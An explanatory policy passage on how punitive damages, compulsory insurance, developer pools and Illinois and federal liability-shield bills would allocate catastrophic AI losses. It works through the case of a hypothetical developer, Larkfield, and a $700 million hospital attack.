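Some disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so the threat of ordinary damages can't make a developer guard against them properly. Weil proposes charging the developer earlier, when its model causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. Courts would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe that could have happened, without requiring proof of malice.

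Suppose Larkfield's model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, of which Larkfield and its insurers could pay only $20 billion. The unpaid $80 billion averages $8 million a year ($80 billion × 1/10,000). If a smaller incident with the same cause reached court once every ten years, punitive damages of $80 million each time would make Larkfield pay that $8 million a year on average.

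In California, insurance can't cover punitive damages. In *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999), the state's Supreme Court refused to let a company recover them from its insurer, even assuming that the insurer had wrongly failed to settle the case. Other states differ, and Tennessee has allowed insurance for punitive damages since 1964. California's rule mostly serves Weil's purpose, because a developer that can't pass the cost to an insurer has a strong reason to avoid it. But money paid to the first victims as punitive damages isn't available to later ones, and a small developer might go bankrupt before paying.

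The US Constitution is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An $80 million award might survive if the smaller incident caused $20 million of harm, a ratio of four to one, but almost certainly would not if it caused $1 million, a ratio of 80 to one. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Juries can still consider the risk to others when judging how bad the conduct was, but the ruling leaves less room for Weil's calculation.

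A court also needs an estimate of the worst case, and the obvious source is the developer's own evaluations. If the developer had written down "one in 10,000", the court could use that figure, but a developer that had never made an estimate could argue that any number was speculation. Weil's rule would therefore work best with a legal duty to test.

### Whether insurers would make developers safer

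Compulsory insurance would do more than compensate victims if insurers pushed developers to take more care. Trout (2025) weighs this effect against moral hazard and concludes that insurers can do more good than harm only where companies were already taking too little care.

On this view, insurers have more to add in cases like Finding A than in cases like Finding B. Customers who get bad medical advice may leave, which gives Larkfield a reason to improve the model even without insurance. The hospital patients in Finding A aren't its customers, so they can't put that pressure on it. Trout's review of pollution insurance fits this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while cover for rare disasters such as large spills seems to have made them more careful. However, as Trout acknowledges, insurers struggle more with losses caused by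 criminals, such as those in Finding A.

Trout compares two kinds of insurance mandate. A weak one would require about $100 million of cover from many companies for many risks, and let insurers exclude catastrophes. The biggest developers would use captive insurers, and little would change. A strong one would require $2 billion or more from a few frontier developers for named catastrophes. It would ban captives, and it would also ban exclusions for harms such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Since no insurer would sell that much cover today, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they refused, the government would make insurance companies offer the cover jointly.

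Schwarcz and Wolff, two scholars of cyber insurance, are much more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They don't expect insurers to price AI cover in a way that rewards safer developers. Cyber insurers have relied on crude measures such as a company's size and industry, and the lawyers they provide have sometimes discouraged written reports.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) offers several replies. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as two-step login. Insurers can test an AI model cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Even a premium based only on a company's size discourages reckless growth. And disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 make it harder to hide evidence.

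Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger argument about prices. If two developers of the same size pay the same premium, neither gains by building a better filter. Trout is more persuasive about conditions of coverage, because an insurer can require a tested filter without knowing exactly how much it is worth. But a condition gives the insurer another way to refuse a claim, so these conditions should be paired with a rule that makes the insurer pay victims first.

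Trout's evidence from nuclear power is also relevant to documented hazards. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. In Trout's case studies, insurers coped fairly well with dangers they had recognised but couldn't measure precisely, and badly with ones nobody had thought of. A pre-release evaluation turns an unforeseen danger into a recognised one. Insurers therefore need these evaluations to sell cover, though they might also use them to refuse claims. Trout works for AIUC, which did not fund the research.

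### Bills that limit developers' liability

No American bill introduced in 2026 appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would instead have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had released a transparency report with the model. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

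The bill defines a critical harm as one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or have acted with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The $700 million hospital attack would fall outside the definition because a criminal directed it, so Larkfield would still be liable. If the model had acted alone and damaged only property, Larkfield would owe $900 million for a $900 million loss but possibly nothing for a $1 billion loss.

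The bill would also leave victims unpaid in the cases where insurance works best, because neither a merely careless developer nor its insurer would owe the victims of a critical harm anything. Similarly, insurance probably won't work without liability behind it, according to comments that the Institute for Law & AI (2025) published on a California policy report. The victims could still sue a reckless developer, but a reckless developer's insurer has the best chance of refusing to pay.

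The bill would still leave developers at legal risk for writing down what they know. Illinois criminal law treats recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the report a developer publishes to earn protection may be the best evidence that it was aware of the risk. The bill would also excuse a developer from the publishing requirements if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it had already evaluated, so a developer that looked closely for differences would be more likely to find one and lose the exemption.

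The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page, and does not appear to have moved since. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires audits and does not limit liability. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 315, so it doesn't help victims sue.

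The RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish how the models work and promptly update the documents when they discover new kinds of failure. This addresses the knowledge problem better, because a developer that hid a fault it had found would lose its protection. A patient could also still sue the doctor, who probably has insurance.

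### A $700 million attack under two regimes

The hospital attack shows how compulsory insurance and a nuclear-style pool would differ. Larkfield again owes $700 million and has $300 million of insurance and $250 million of its own money. Suppose the pool has five developers, including Larkfield, and each promises up to $100 million after a disaster at any of them. Each developer then pays $80 million toward the $400 million that the insurance doesn't cover.

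| Regime | Victims receive if the cover is good | Victims receive if Larkfield hid a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary insurance, as now | $550 million | $250 million |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer and victims share Larkfield's assets | $550 million | $443 million |
| Compulsory insurance, victims come first | $550 million | $550 million |
| Nuclear-style pool, insurer can still refuse | $700 million | $570 million |
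| Nuclear-style pool, insurer must pay | $700 million | $700 million |

The second and third rows differ because of the insurer's right to sue Larkfield. After paying $300 million, the insurer would claim it back from a company that still owed the victims $400 million. If the insurer and the victims shared Larkfield's $250 million in proportion to their claims, the insurer would get $107 million that would otherwise go to the victims. A legislature that copies the motor insurance rule should therefore make the insurer wait until the victims have been paid.

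The pool does best for the victims of this attack, but it would cover a smaller share of a much larger loss. If the loss were $5 billion, the insurance and the five developers would pay $800 million, or 16%. If the law also capped liability at that total, as the Price-Anderson Act does, the victims couldn't claim the $150 million that Larkfield had left.

The pool also gives Larkfield less reason to be careful. Its share of a $700 million loss is $80 million, so halving the 0.5% risk with a $1 million filter would save it only $200,000 a year on average. The other four developers would save a total of $800,000, and the insurer would save $750,000. They would have good reason to insist on the filter, or even to pay for it, if they were allowed to see Larkfield's test results. Nuclear operators have done something like this since Three Mile Island through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations,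 which inspects plants and shares what it finds. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive lost his job.
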